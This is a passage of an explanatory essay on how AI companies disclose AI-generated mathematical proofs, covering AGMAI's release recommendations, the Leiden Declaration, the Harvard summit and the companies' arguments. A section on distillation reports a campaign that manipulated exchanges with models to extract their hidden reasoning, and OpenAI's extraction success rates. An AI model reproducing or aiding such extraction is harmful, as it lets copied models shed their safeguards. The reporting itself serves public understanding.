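András Juhász of the University of Oxford has much less sympathy for the complaint. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians exist to advance public knowledge and understanding, and that the public does not owe them a rewarding journey. He compares people who want to keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI, but decline because they value the slow process of running experiments. He makes an exception for problems that don't matter to anyone else. He also notes that many mathematicians began to call problems mere proxies only once AI had overtaken them at solving problems.

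Thurston's essay shows that the idea is older than that, though Juhász is right about how the profession used to award prizes. His cancer example is a good argument against banning AI, but neither the medallists nor Cohn propose a ban. His defence of AI proofs applies to those that are "checkable, human-readable", because other people can then study and generalise the techniques. Cohn wants such proofs too, and differs from Juhász mainly on how often AI provides them and who should do the work when it doesn't.

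Idrissi takes a position between them. He values explanation most, but he doesn't see theorem proving as merely a proxy for it, because knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof is ugly. If an AI used a huge case-by-case argument to settle a question that had bothered him for years, he would be very interested but would consider the work unfinished. He also points out that five years ago arXiv was already sending him far more mathematics each day than one person could absorb. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further. He thinks people who value mathematical truth for its own sake should welcome truths from AI whether or not anyone can understand them.

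In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) agrees that the main point of mathematics is human understanding, but finds AI tremendously useful for it. He thinks his colleagues are really mourning the sense of illumination that comes with a discovery, and a community built around teaching and shared work. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* likewise describes the loss as people no longer solving problems and writing up the solutions themselves. Even full disclosure would not help with this, because someone who reads a company's complete records is still reading about a discovery that a machine made.

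### When an exposition would be enough

Tao also shares the other mathematicians' complaints. He signed the declaration, and Baker quotes him as warning that AI solutions can be a net loss for mathematics, "particularly without full transparency into the solution process". But he wants to know where AI's limits lie, while his colleagues want ideas that someone has explained and credited, and these require different disclosures. The professor choosing thesis problems would need a list of the problems a model had failed to solve, as well as clear expositions to help her understand the proofs it had found.

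A good exposition would often help mathematicians understand a proof as well as a record of the search would. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. According to Alonso's (2026) summary in *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*, such an explanation shows how anyone would think of the proof and why the theorem is worth asking about. It doesn't have to describe how the proof was actually found. Van den Essen's route to the Jacobian counterexample is useful to someone looking for similar examples whether or not Claude took it. Claude's actual route might be a worse guide, because nothing guarantees that a model found the simplest path, and few people would choose to learn about Navier–Stokes from the agents' notes.

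The record is more useful to someone who wants to push a result further. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Charles-Albert Lehalle (2026) argues that authors should point out which steps keep a result from being stronger and which ones other people could reuse. He recalls that when he published two of his own papers, the main discussions were about whether to split one in two and which mathematical language to use for the other, and nobody questioned whether the proofs were correct. An expert can often find the steps that limit a result by checking what each one assumes, but a finished proof doesn't show which attempts to strengthen them failed. For instance, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction relies on an outside force, and anyone hoping to remove the force would want to know whether the agents had tried to do so and where they got stuck.

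Questions of credit are harder to settle by explaining the proof. A careful writer can cite every earlier paper that resembles the proof, which would answer much of the medallists' complaint about citations. But outsiders would need the company's records to find out whether the model actually drew on one of those papers, or on an idea that somebody typed into a prompt. Disclosure would do little to address Auffinger's worry about sharing, just as it would do little to address Tao's.

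*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people come to understand mathematics partly by writing it up, so a polished exposition no longer shows that anyone understands the proof if a model wrote it. A company could publish one without any employee having followed the argument. Collas noticed a related problem in one of the manuscripts that OpenAI released with Astra's ten results in August. The company had acknowledged human help with the writing, but the manuscript named no one, so a reader who got stuck had no co-author to contact.

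## What mathematicians ask companies to publish

The Fields medallists' declaration didn't specify what AI companies should publish. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has given a more detailed answer. The group began after the declaration appeared, when OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, and its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

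AGMAI announced itself on 21 September. The same day, OpenAI said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes result had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it had begun training the model on 28 August, 24 days earlier, and that how fast it progressed had surprised the company's own mathematicians.

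OpenAI gave no details of the results, so anyone working on a well-known open problem had reason to wonder whether OpenAI already had a proof, and had no way to find out. A doctoral student two years into such a problem had to decide whether to carry on. AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release these results.

Some mathematicians suspected that the group was working for OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that only the nine members take part in its discussions, that nobody pays them, and that they can speak freely in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". That exception may matter, because a group that advises on unreleased results could learn things it can't repeat.

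Hairer acknowledged that companies could ignore the group's advice, and he expected them to try to spin whatever the group said for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor scholarship if they refused to explain how to do better. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites".

In a comment below the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice would help. He wrote that if companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic do employ mathematicians, so ignorance is unlikely to explain badly written papers. But a public list is useful even if the companies already know what's on it, because outsiders can compare each release with it.

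### The survey

AGMAI used an online form to ask mathematicians what a responsible release would look like. The questions were about the situation OpenAI had just created by announcing that it had many results without giving details. Over 600 people replied, and the group published its advice on 29 September, eight days after announcing the form. It addressed the advice to every AI company likely to have a significant effect on mathematics, although the form had asked only about OpenAI's case.

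AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says the recommendations have the support of "a clear plurality of respondents". A plurality is the largest group, which may be less than half of the respondents.

The respondents also chose to reply, so they aren't a representative sample of mathematicians. People with strong views were probably more likely to fill in the form, but some of the angriest may have avoided a group that OpenAI had helped bring about, so it's hard to tell which way the answers were biased. Several hundred people cared enough to respond within days, but their answers can't be used to estimate how many mathematicians would support any particular request.

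### Papers that someone understands, and papers that nobody does

By long-standing convention, a mathematical paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. AGMAI's requests depend on whether anyone can do this for an AI-generated paper.

If a mathematician fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI asks only that they do what mathematicians already do, which is to post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal for peer review, and give talks about it. If nobody understands the paper yet, AGMAI makes a longer list of requests about what the company should release, and asks it to help pay for the work of understanding the paper.

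The company decides which description fits, so it could claim more understanding than it has. The talks help check this, because specialists in the audience will ask why a step works or whether a condition is necessary, and a speaker who has only read the model's summary will struggle to answer.

This division leaves a gap because the requests for prompts, reasoning and failures apply only to papers that nobody yet understands, and mathematicians have never expected an ordinary paper to list the problems its author couldn't solve. A company could therefore ask an employee to master a proof, publish it in a good journal and disclose nothing about how the model found it. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which fits on three lines, would easily qualify. Mathematicians who mainly want a clear explanation might be content with such a paper, but the professor choosing thesis problems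 would still not know what the model had failed to solve.

### What to publish with each result

For each paper that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asks the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a "(summarized) chain of thought", the time taken and the estimated computing cost.

The model's name lets readers connect its results. If six proofs in different fields came from the same model, readers can judge its range from all six. They can learn little else from an internal model's name until the company releases the model.

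The prompts show how much mathematical help people gave the model in writing. If the company publishes the later prompts as well as the first, they also show much of how people steered the model. But someone who reads 20 drafts and lets the model continue with the best makes an important mathematical choice without typing any mathematics, so the prompts don't show it. AGMAI doesn't ask for a separate account of such choices.

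A summary of the reasoning might show which known techniques the model combined and which approaches it gave up on. It is much easier to read than the full trace, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out, and for a very large run that is almost everything. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, so a 10,000-word summary would contain one word for roughly every ten million they wrote. It might well describe the successful idea accurately but omit a failed approach that another researcher is about to spend a year trying.

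AGMAI also strongly encourages companies to release other material that shows how the model reached a result, such as its first version of a proof. The first version matters because the group also wants companies to tidy up the papers, which can remove the "natural friction" that Tao values. With both versions, a reader can learn the proof from the tidied one and look for traces of the search in the first.

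Knowing how long a proof took to find and how much it cost helps people judge how easily someone else could get a similar result. If a proof took an hour and $50 of computing, anyone working on a related question should expect competition as soon as the model becomes public. Far fewer people could get a similar result if it required thousands of agents and millions of dollars.

In August, OpenAI gave the cost of Astra's ten solutions. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve.

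### Counting the failures

AGMAI's last request about the initial release comes closest to Tao's complaint. AGMAI wants companies to document how AI came to be used on each problem they publish a solution to. A mathematician on the staff may have cared about the problem for years, the company may have fed the model a whole database of open problems, or somebody may have heard that other people were close to a solution. Tao fears that such rumours will lead others to use AI on a problem, and outsiders can currently only guess how often this happens.

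A company that releases many results at once should also publish a document covering all of them. The document should explain how the company chose its problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

With these answers, the professor choosing thesis problems could tell whether a company had tried 50 problems or 4,000, and whether a high success rate came from careful selection.

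But the professor needs to know which problems the models failed on, and AGMAI asks only how many. A count of 300 failures in her field would reassure her that plenty of problems are still out of reach, but she still wouldn't know whether her five are among the 300 or whether nobody has tried them yet. AGMAI's request for times and costs covers only the results that a company releases, so it leaves out how long the models worked on the problems they failed to solve.

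The phrase "comparable difficulty" leaves a lot to the company's judgement, too. Suppose its model tries 400 problems and solves 40, a success rate of 10 per cent. If the company judges 300 of the 360 failures to be much harder than anything the model solved and leaves them out, it reports 40 successes and 60 failures, an apparent success rate of 40 per cent. The company could do this honestly, because people tend to think a problem was harder once a model has failed on it, and Tao argues that AI has made difficulty hard to judge. A list of every problem the models tried would avoid the issue, because readers could make their own comparisons.

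The count also applies only to releases of many results. A company that announced its solutions one at a time would have to explain how it came to work on each problem, but not how many similar ones its model had failed to solve. AGMAI had OpenAI's 100 results in mind, which probably explains the wording. It would be easy to extend the request by asking each company for a running total.

### Papers that other people can use

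AGMAI wants companies to search the literature before they release a proof, instead of leaving that work to readers. They should look for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Earlier authors then get credit without anyone having to establish what the model knew. Readers can trace an idea to an earlier paper, but they can't tell from the citation whether the model took it from there.

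AGMAI also asks companies to have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, and without the rambling and invented terminology that can make AI proofs almost unreadable. It accepts that current models may not write or credit sources as well as a good mathematician, but still expects companies to do the best they can with them. Tao's "analysis-required" label would require an explanation of selected problems, whereas AGMAI asks for at least a readable proof of all of them.

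Companies should also supply a formal proof as far as possible. AGMAI wants these proofs to meet the standards of people who work with formal proofs, including a "challenge file for comparator", a program that checks Lean proofs. The challenge file states the theorem without its proof, and comparator confirms that the much longer solution proves exactly that statement. A mathematician can then read just the short challenge file to make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem.

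Some proofs depend on established theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean. Translating them could delay a release for a long time, so AGMAI lets companies publish first if they state clearly what the computer has and hasn't checked. It would also like them to supply data that links each part of the written proof to the matching part of the formal one. A reader stuck on a sentence could then go straight to the formal version, where every step is explicit.

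Finally, the papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. It should give every paper a permanent identifier, record what changes and when, and preferably let readers comment so they can warn others about errors. If a company finds a mistake in a paper on its own website, it can replace the file, and someone who cited the old version may never notice. AGMAI also strongly advises companies against using mathematical results to market their models.

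The complete list covers most of what a company could disclose, but it omits training data.

### Paying for understanding

Even a company that published everything on the list might leave mathematicians with hundreds of papers that nobody understood. AGMAI therefore argues that a company that releases such papers must take responsibility for making sure people understand them, and should provide significant funding, with the amount depending on how important and complex the results are. This answers Henry Cohn's point about technical debt, since the company would help reduce the debt it had created.

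The group proposes that existing non-profit institutions, which already have procedures for awarding grants, should choose what the money supports, rather than the companies or AGMAI. If OpenAI picked the projects, it could pay for workshops on its most famous results and neglect a less famous paper with a more useful method. Researchers who hoped for the next grant might also hesitate to criticise the company.

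Funding can give people time to read a proof, but it can't make them want to read it. The people best able to explain a proof often have research of their own, and AGMAI insists that the work should remain "organic and community led". If mathematicians aren't interested in a result, it may stay unread. That could be the right outcome for many results, since mathematicians already ignore plenty of correct theorems that people have proved.

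### Stopping the tests, or sharing the models

All of these requests are AGMAI's second choice. The group begins the document by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. It says the trouble with these models is that the wider scientific community can't use them, so it seems to object more to internal models than to commercial ones that anyone can pay for.

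Under such a rule, Alpöge could still have used the public Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, but OpenAI couldn't have used internal models to refute the unit distance conjecture, solve the ten problems it announced in August, or settle Navier–Stokes. Many of these results would presumably have come later anyway, once the models were public and somebody asked them the right question, so the rule would mainly change who could try the models on these problems first.

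Ending private tests would also remove part of the need for disclosure, because companies would have no private failures to report. Mathematicians could try their own problems on the same models, although they would still have to tell each other about failed attempts.

AGMAI returns to access at the end of its recommendations. Capucci (2026), who summarised them on Mastodon the next morning, understood the group to be saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. He liked both this idea and the opening request to stop.

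Access might well be more useful to the professor than a list of failures, because she could test her five problems on the model herself before giving them to students, and again when a better model came out. But she couldn't afford to run 10,000 agents for several days, so a company might still solve a problem that the model had failed to solve in her test. Giving every mathematician such a model would be fairer, but it wouldn't make people feel safer about sharing their ideas, because any colleague who heard about a promising question could try to solve it overnight.

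OpenAI has followed some of this advice but rejected the most important part. When it released hundreds of results in October, it wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the recommendations, but that it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics.

### The Leiden Declaration and the Harvard summit

Mathematicians had begun to write rules for AI before OpenAI approached anyone. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and others met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. A smaller group then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which it published on 2 June 2026. More than 2,600 people signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it through its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann,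 who later joined AGMAI.

Secrecy was already one of the group's concerns. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the group, told Sloman that technology companies often keep key details private (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, 2026). Sloman gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The company announced in 2024 that the system had solved three difficult competition problems, but did not publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

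After AGMAI made its recommendations, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) on 22 and 23 October 2026 to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) opens with ten main recommendations, most of them for mathematicians and the institutions that employ and fund them.

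| | AGMAI, September 2026 | Leiden Declaration, June 2026 | Harvard CMSA, October 2026 (main recommendations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly addressed to | AI companies | Mathematicians, their organisations and governments | Mathematicians, universities and funders |
| How a model found a proof | Model, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost | A section in each paper on tools and computing | No specific request |
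| Failed problems | Number of comparable failures, for large releases | No specific request | No specific request |
| Earlier work | Search for related ideas and cite them | Credit sources, and admit where this isn't possible | Reaffirm norms of attribution |
| Where to publish | Independent repository, or a journal if someone understands the paper | Peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books | Curated repositories and new formats |
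| Training data | Not on the list | No use without consent | No specific request |
| Internal models | Stop testing advanced problems on them | No specific request | No specific request |

The Leiden Declaration is less demanding than AGMAI's list about disclosing the process behind a proof. Its working group asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, but leaves the contents fairly open. An author could name the model and the computing used without including any prompts. The declaration also contains no request for failed attempts.

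The working group's text is also less direct with companies. The group asks collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues. This gave mathematicians some leverage while companies needed their help, because mathematicians could refuse to take part. The request is less clear for a company whose own staff and models do all the work. The text describes AI as it was in May 2026, and within four months OpenAI had an internal model that could solve a Millennium problem.

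On other points, the working group asks for more than AGMAI does. It wants authors to state when they can't trace the sources of a result, so that readers don't mistake a short list of references for a complete one. It wants mathematicians' organisations to insist that nobody uses an author's work as training data without consent. It also asks that people in industrial collaborations be free to speak openly about a company's policies and priorities. Outsiders learned more about Astra's failures when the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown mentioned on X that it had solved no Millennium problems.

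The Leiden group also demands peer review for mathematical results in general, whereas AGMAI asks for it only when a mathematician understands the paper. This exception is practical, because a referee who doubts a step has to be able to ask the author about it, and a paper that nobody understands has no author who can answer. Peer review is also slow. If mathematicians had to wait a year for details of a model's work, as they did with AlphaProof, they would be reading about a system that the company had probably replaced. AGMAI wants significant results out "as soon as possible", and relies on formal proofs and public comments until people understand the results.

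The main recommendations from the Harvard summit call for universities, industry and government to build lasting partnerships guided by mathematicians. They do not include publishing prompts, reasoning or failures. They are much friendlier to companies than AGMAI's opening request, perhaps because some participants worked in industry. Of the three documents, the summit's is the weakest response to Tao's complaint.

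It does more to address the problems that disclosure can't solve. The participants want departments to reward people who turn AI-generated proofs of significant results into readable mathematics, work that Cohn had said earns too little credit. AGMAI's funding would pay for some of that work, but young researchers also need to know that it will count towards a permanent job. The participants would also give credit for independent proofs and partial progress that AI has overtaken, so a student whose problem a model solves in the third year would still get credit for the first two years' work.

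They even suggest that, for now, departments consider accepting research statements that leave out future plans. Mathematicians normally use these statements in job applications to describe the questions they hope to work on next. Omitting the plans would spare applicants from giving their best ideas to strangers who might enter them into a model. It would also make it harder for hiring committees to recognise people who ask good questions, a skill that many mathematicians expect to matter more than proving theorems.

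## The case for the companies, and doubts about the complaint

About two months before AGMAI made its requests, OpenAI began explaining its approach to publishing results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said less in this dispute, so the companies' case consists mostly of OpenAI's statements, plus arguments that others make or could make on their behalf.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its August announcement of Astra's results, that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about. It said that people who claimed authorship of an AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". This is a good reason to leave human authors off the title page, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't name the staff who helped with the writing,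 which was Collas's complaint.

OpenAI also took responsibility for the correctness of the ten proofs and released the model's "narration of its thinking process" for each. Mathematicians also expect an author to understand the argument.

When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result in September, it said it was publishing so that people would know how fast AI is advancing and what its next models might be able to do. It did not intend to claim the prize. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI started the work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

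OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with their result on the Euler equations with an outside force, and denied having seen their work before they released it. It had proposed a joint announcement because it believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had also solved Navier–Stokes. According to Willison, OpenAI also offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to have him write a paper about OpenAI's result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

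By October, OpenAI was publishing some details of its process "to promote scientific transparency and openness". It defended its tests of internal models by saying that it wants to give scientists the best tools it can and has to evaluate those tools while it develops them. *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that OpenAI had already said AGMAI would not advise it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

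OpenAI did not explain in any of these three announcements why it kept the full reasoning traces private. It has given a general reason for protecting its models' reasoning, but in reports about security, not mathematics.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Alpöge found the Jacobian counterexample with a public model, and Buckmaster described their work on fluids as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. But Anthropic also tries internal models on famous problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved.

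Google DeepMind reported all its attempts at Erdős problems but was slow to publish AlphaProof's methods. Speaking of AI proofs in general, Portegies, the Leiden group's convener, told Scientific American that "we retreat behind closed doors because there is now a lot of commercial interest". This is an outsider's inference, and DeepMind did not give commercial interest as a reason for the delay.

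Other outsiders are harsher. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a Mastodon server popular with mathematicians, sees the announcements as a contest between technology companies trying to raise their value before going public. This motive and OpenAI's stated reason could both be true, since news about the pace of progress is also good advertising. But a company that wants the public to know how capable its models are should want to publish their failures too, because a list of successes alone makes the models look more capable than they are.

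### A correct proof is correct however a model found it

The simplest defence of the companies is that mathematicians now have proofs they didn't have before. They can use a theorem without knowing how its proof was found, just as they use theorems whose authors died without leaving notes.

The unit distance result is good evidence for this. OpenAI announced it in May, and by August the company could list five papers that built on it. One shows that the sum-product conjecture, about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have, is false for real numbers. Another is about how long a computer must take to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. OpenAI had published an abridged reasoning trace with the original proof, so the trace may have helped some of these authors, but none had the complete record.

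Neither Tao nor the Fields medallists deny that such proofs are useful, but they worry about what mathematics loses when the proofs arrive quickly, in large numbers and without explanation. theHigherGeometer replies that the benefits to mathematics don't arrive "in a vacuum", because they come from trillion-dollar companies that could have used the same computing power on medicine or the environment. Still, theHigherGeometer wouldn't mind if a company released all its data on the solved problems with some humility and openly asked mathematicians to help make sense of them.

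Formal proofs strengthen the companies' case. Hartnett writes that programs such as Lean can give "ironclad assurances" that a proof is valid, so readers don't have to trust the company, the model or a referee. This is an important difference from the experimental sciences. If a drug company runs 20 trials and publishes only the one that succeeded, that trial is much weaker evidence than it looks. But an AI company's failures don't weaken the proofs it publishes, even if it tried 4,000 problems to get 40 proofs.

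But OpenAI's announcements also make claims about its models, which Lean can't check. OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes result to report on the progress of its models. How capable a model is and how much people helped it are empirical questions, and hidden failures distort the answers as they do in a drug trial. So OpenAI's reason for publishing is a good argument for disclosing more.

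A Lean file can't show who deserves credit either. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", points out that the only author on the Navier–Stokes manuscript is "OPENAI". Readers can't tell where the strategy came from, or what the company's researchers did and what the agents did. OpenAI thinks honesty requires keeping human authors off the title page, but it could still answer those questions in a paragraph on contributions.

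### Was mathematics ever open?

Tao wrote in his September thread that secrecy about promising problems would reverse centuries of open science. In an online discussion of the thread, one commenter called this "a misstatement of mathematical history", while granting that it was "not untrue". The commenter noted that Carl Friedrich Gauss was highly competitive, and cited the feud between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over who had invented calculus and the story that Pythagoras's followers forbade anyone to reveal that the square root of 2 is irrational.

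Others in the discussion objected that the Pythagoras story isn't good history, that Tao had never said everyone followed the tradition, and that mathematicians had become much more collegial over the past 70 to 100 years. One argued that feuds like Newton's were part of the reason mathematicians now try to share and give credit. The first commenter then said that open science was "super valuable" and that they had meant the history to make complaints about AI better informed.

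A better example comes from sixteenth-century Italy, where mathematicians competed in public contests and a secret method could help them win money and jobs. Around 1515 Scipione del Ferro, a professor in Bologna, discovered how to solve equations such as x³ + 6x = 20. He never published the method, but he taught it to a student, Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, to a contest in which each man set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia worked out the method himself shortly before the deadline and won easily. He also kept the method secret.

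Anyone could check an answer. If x = 2, then x³ + 6x is 8 + 12 = 20. But nobody could learn the method from the number 2. For an equation of the form x³ + px = q, it gives

x = ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) + q/2) − ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) − q/2).

Here q/2 is 10 and p/3 is 2, so the square root is √108, or about 10.392. The two cube roots are about 2.732 and 0.732, and their difference is 2. Tartaglia could prove that he had solved a problem without revealing his method, as the companies can today.

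The rest of the story is less helpful to the companies. In 1539 Tartaglia told Girolamo Cardano the method after Cardano swore not to publish it. Cardano's student Lodovico Ferrari then worked out how to solve equations containing x⁴, but his solution relied on Tartaglia's method, so publishing it would have broken Cardano's oath. Cardano published both methods in 1545, after learning that del Ferro had found the first one before Tartaglia. Other mathematicians had to wait several years for Ferrari's discovery because Tartaglia had wanted his own method kept secret.

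Recent mathematicians have kept secrets as well. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years without telling most of his colleagues, because he found that even casual conversations about such a famous problem drew so much interest that he couldn't concentrate. But he eventually published a proof that other specialists could study and ask him about.

The companies' defenders could also point out a double standard, since mathematicians don't publish lists of the problems they have failed to solve. But mathematicians have had less need to, because a person can seriously attempt only a few hard problems in a career, and colleagues usually hear about some of the failures. A company can try thousands of problems in a few weeks without any outsider knowing. Tao's "centuries of open science" had plenty of exceptions, but the history doesn't show that they benefited mathematics.

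### Trade secrets

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods private. Competitors could copy a prompt that makes a model keep working on a hard problem, or a good way to organise thousands of agents. They could also use a record of failed runs to see which approaches aren't worth paying for.

The prompts for Navier–Stokes probably weren't a closely guarded secret, though. OpenAI says it offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge, even though Alpöge works for Anthropic, a rival. The offer may have had conditions, but OpenAI is unlikely to have made it if a rival could use the prompts to do serious damage. OpenAI also described publicly how it divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem.

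The trade-secret argument is weaker still for failures, because a competitor can't copy a method from knowing only that a model tried 400 problems and solved 40. A company might understandably prefer not to publish a figure that could disappoint customers or investors, but that doesn't make the figure a trade secret.

### Training rival models on published reasoning

The case for keeping full reasoning traces private is stronger. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Final answers alone don't show how to reach them, but with full traces the student can learn to imitate each step, including how the stronger model detects a mistake and changes course.

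OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, reported that a group had been trying since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The group manipulated its exchanges with the models so that they would reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI warned that extracting the reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

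In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* went further, presenting distillation as a safety issue as well as a commercial one. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries. OpenAI had also made its traces much harder to extract. In its internal tests, attempts to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

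In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people who copy a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards, so they could end up with a powerful model that helps with requests the original would refuse. It lists distillation from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of the problem.

It is unclear how much a rival would gain from traces about mathematics. OpenAI's experiment was about coding and security, but Interconnects' *The distillation panic* names mathematical reasoning as a skill that developers often transfer through distillation. It also cautions that modern training has so many stages that it is hard to isolate the exact effect of the source model.

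The amount of text also matters, because a student model learns more from more examples. Astra needed so few tokens for its ten results that those traces would give a rival only a fairly small training set. The full Navier–Stokes record would be a very large collection of advanced reasoning, so OpenAI has a good reason not to post all of it online.

AGMAI would accept a summary of the reasoning, which mostly avoids the problem, since OpenAI's experiment suggests that summaries are less useful to a rival. Summaries still carry some risk, because researchers have trained models to reconstruct detailed traces from final answers, with or without a summary, and other models improved when they learned from the reconstructions. But since this can work from an answer alone, a company would have to stop publishing proofs to eliminate the risk.

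O'Shei has a different objection to hidden reasoning. He argues that people who use AI agents pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. He worries about agents that might do something destructive, which is a more urgent problem than an unexplained proof. Still, OpenAI could let a few mathematicians search the full Navier–Stokes record under a confidentiality agreement and report what they found without giving rivals anything to train on.

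None of this justifies hiding failures, costs or the amount of human help. The professor choosing thesis problems doesn't need to see any of a model's reasoning trace to learn which problems it has failed to solve.

### Free access instead of records

In its August announcement, OpenAI drew attention to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The company called widespread access "fundamental" to supporting researchers as AI changes their fields.

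For many purposes, access to a model is more useful to a mathematician than a record of how it found a proof. With access, she can test the model on her own problems, ask it to explain a step she doesn't understand, or ask it to try again without an assumption she dislikes, none of which she can do with a record.

But the programme covers ChatGPT models, not the internal model that solved Navier–Stokes. A researcher who tests her problem on the public model learns little about what the internal one can do, and AGMAI objects to private tests for much the same reason. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly. In its September statement about AGMAI, it wrote that careful deployment is important beyond mathematics because new mathematics may have a wide range of applications. That may be a good reason for delay, but until the release only OpenAI can test the model.

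Free access also requires mathematicians to trust the company, because using the model on an unpublished idea means typing it into a system whose owner may be working on the same problem. Axios saw this as the central question in the Navier–Stokes dispute, and noted that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of having their conversations used for training. That option may not reassure mathematicians who have just watched OpenAI spend millions of dollars on a problem because of a rumour.

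### Where the sides really disagree

Both sides can accept that the proofs are correct, that mathematicians have sometimes kept secrets, and that companies shouldn't have to publish every token. They still disagree about whether anyone can check where a proof's ideas came from. A company can give fair credit without opening its files if a careful literature search is enough to find the sources. But a search of published papers won't reveal whether the model picked up an idea from a prompt or someone's private conversation, and even the company may be unable to trace an idea through its training data.

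They also disagree about how much outsiders can learn without the companies' records. Mathematicians may be able to find AI's limits by testing public models, and to recover the important ideas by studying finished proofs. If so, the records would save time but wouldn't be essential. The records matter much more if internal models are far ahead of public ones, or if the failed approaches contain ideas that nobody can reconstruct from the proof.

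Finally, Tao wrote of a "refusal" to disclose, but OpenAI says it is improving its standards as mathematicians tell it what they want. When Tao used that word, no one had yet given the companies a detailed list of what to publish with each result. With AGMAI's list, readers can compare what OpenAI released in October with what mathematicians had asked for in September.

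## Whether anyone can check where a proof's ideas came from

Provenance is the record of where the ideas in a proof came from, including earlier papers, prompts and training data. It became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been putting unpublished drafts about fluids into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, when OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody has shown that the drafts helped the model, but Buckmaster and everyone else outside OpenAI have no way to find out whether they did.

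### The missing step

Both teams built on public work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. According to Quanta Magazine, they construct a flow from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth outside force, but together the layers form a flow that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was no longer smooth, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth force.

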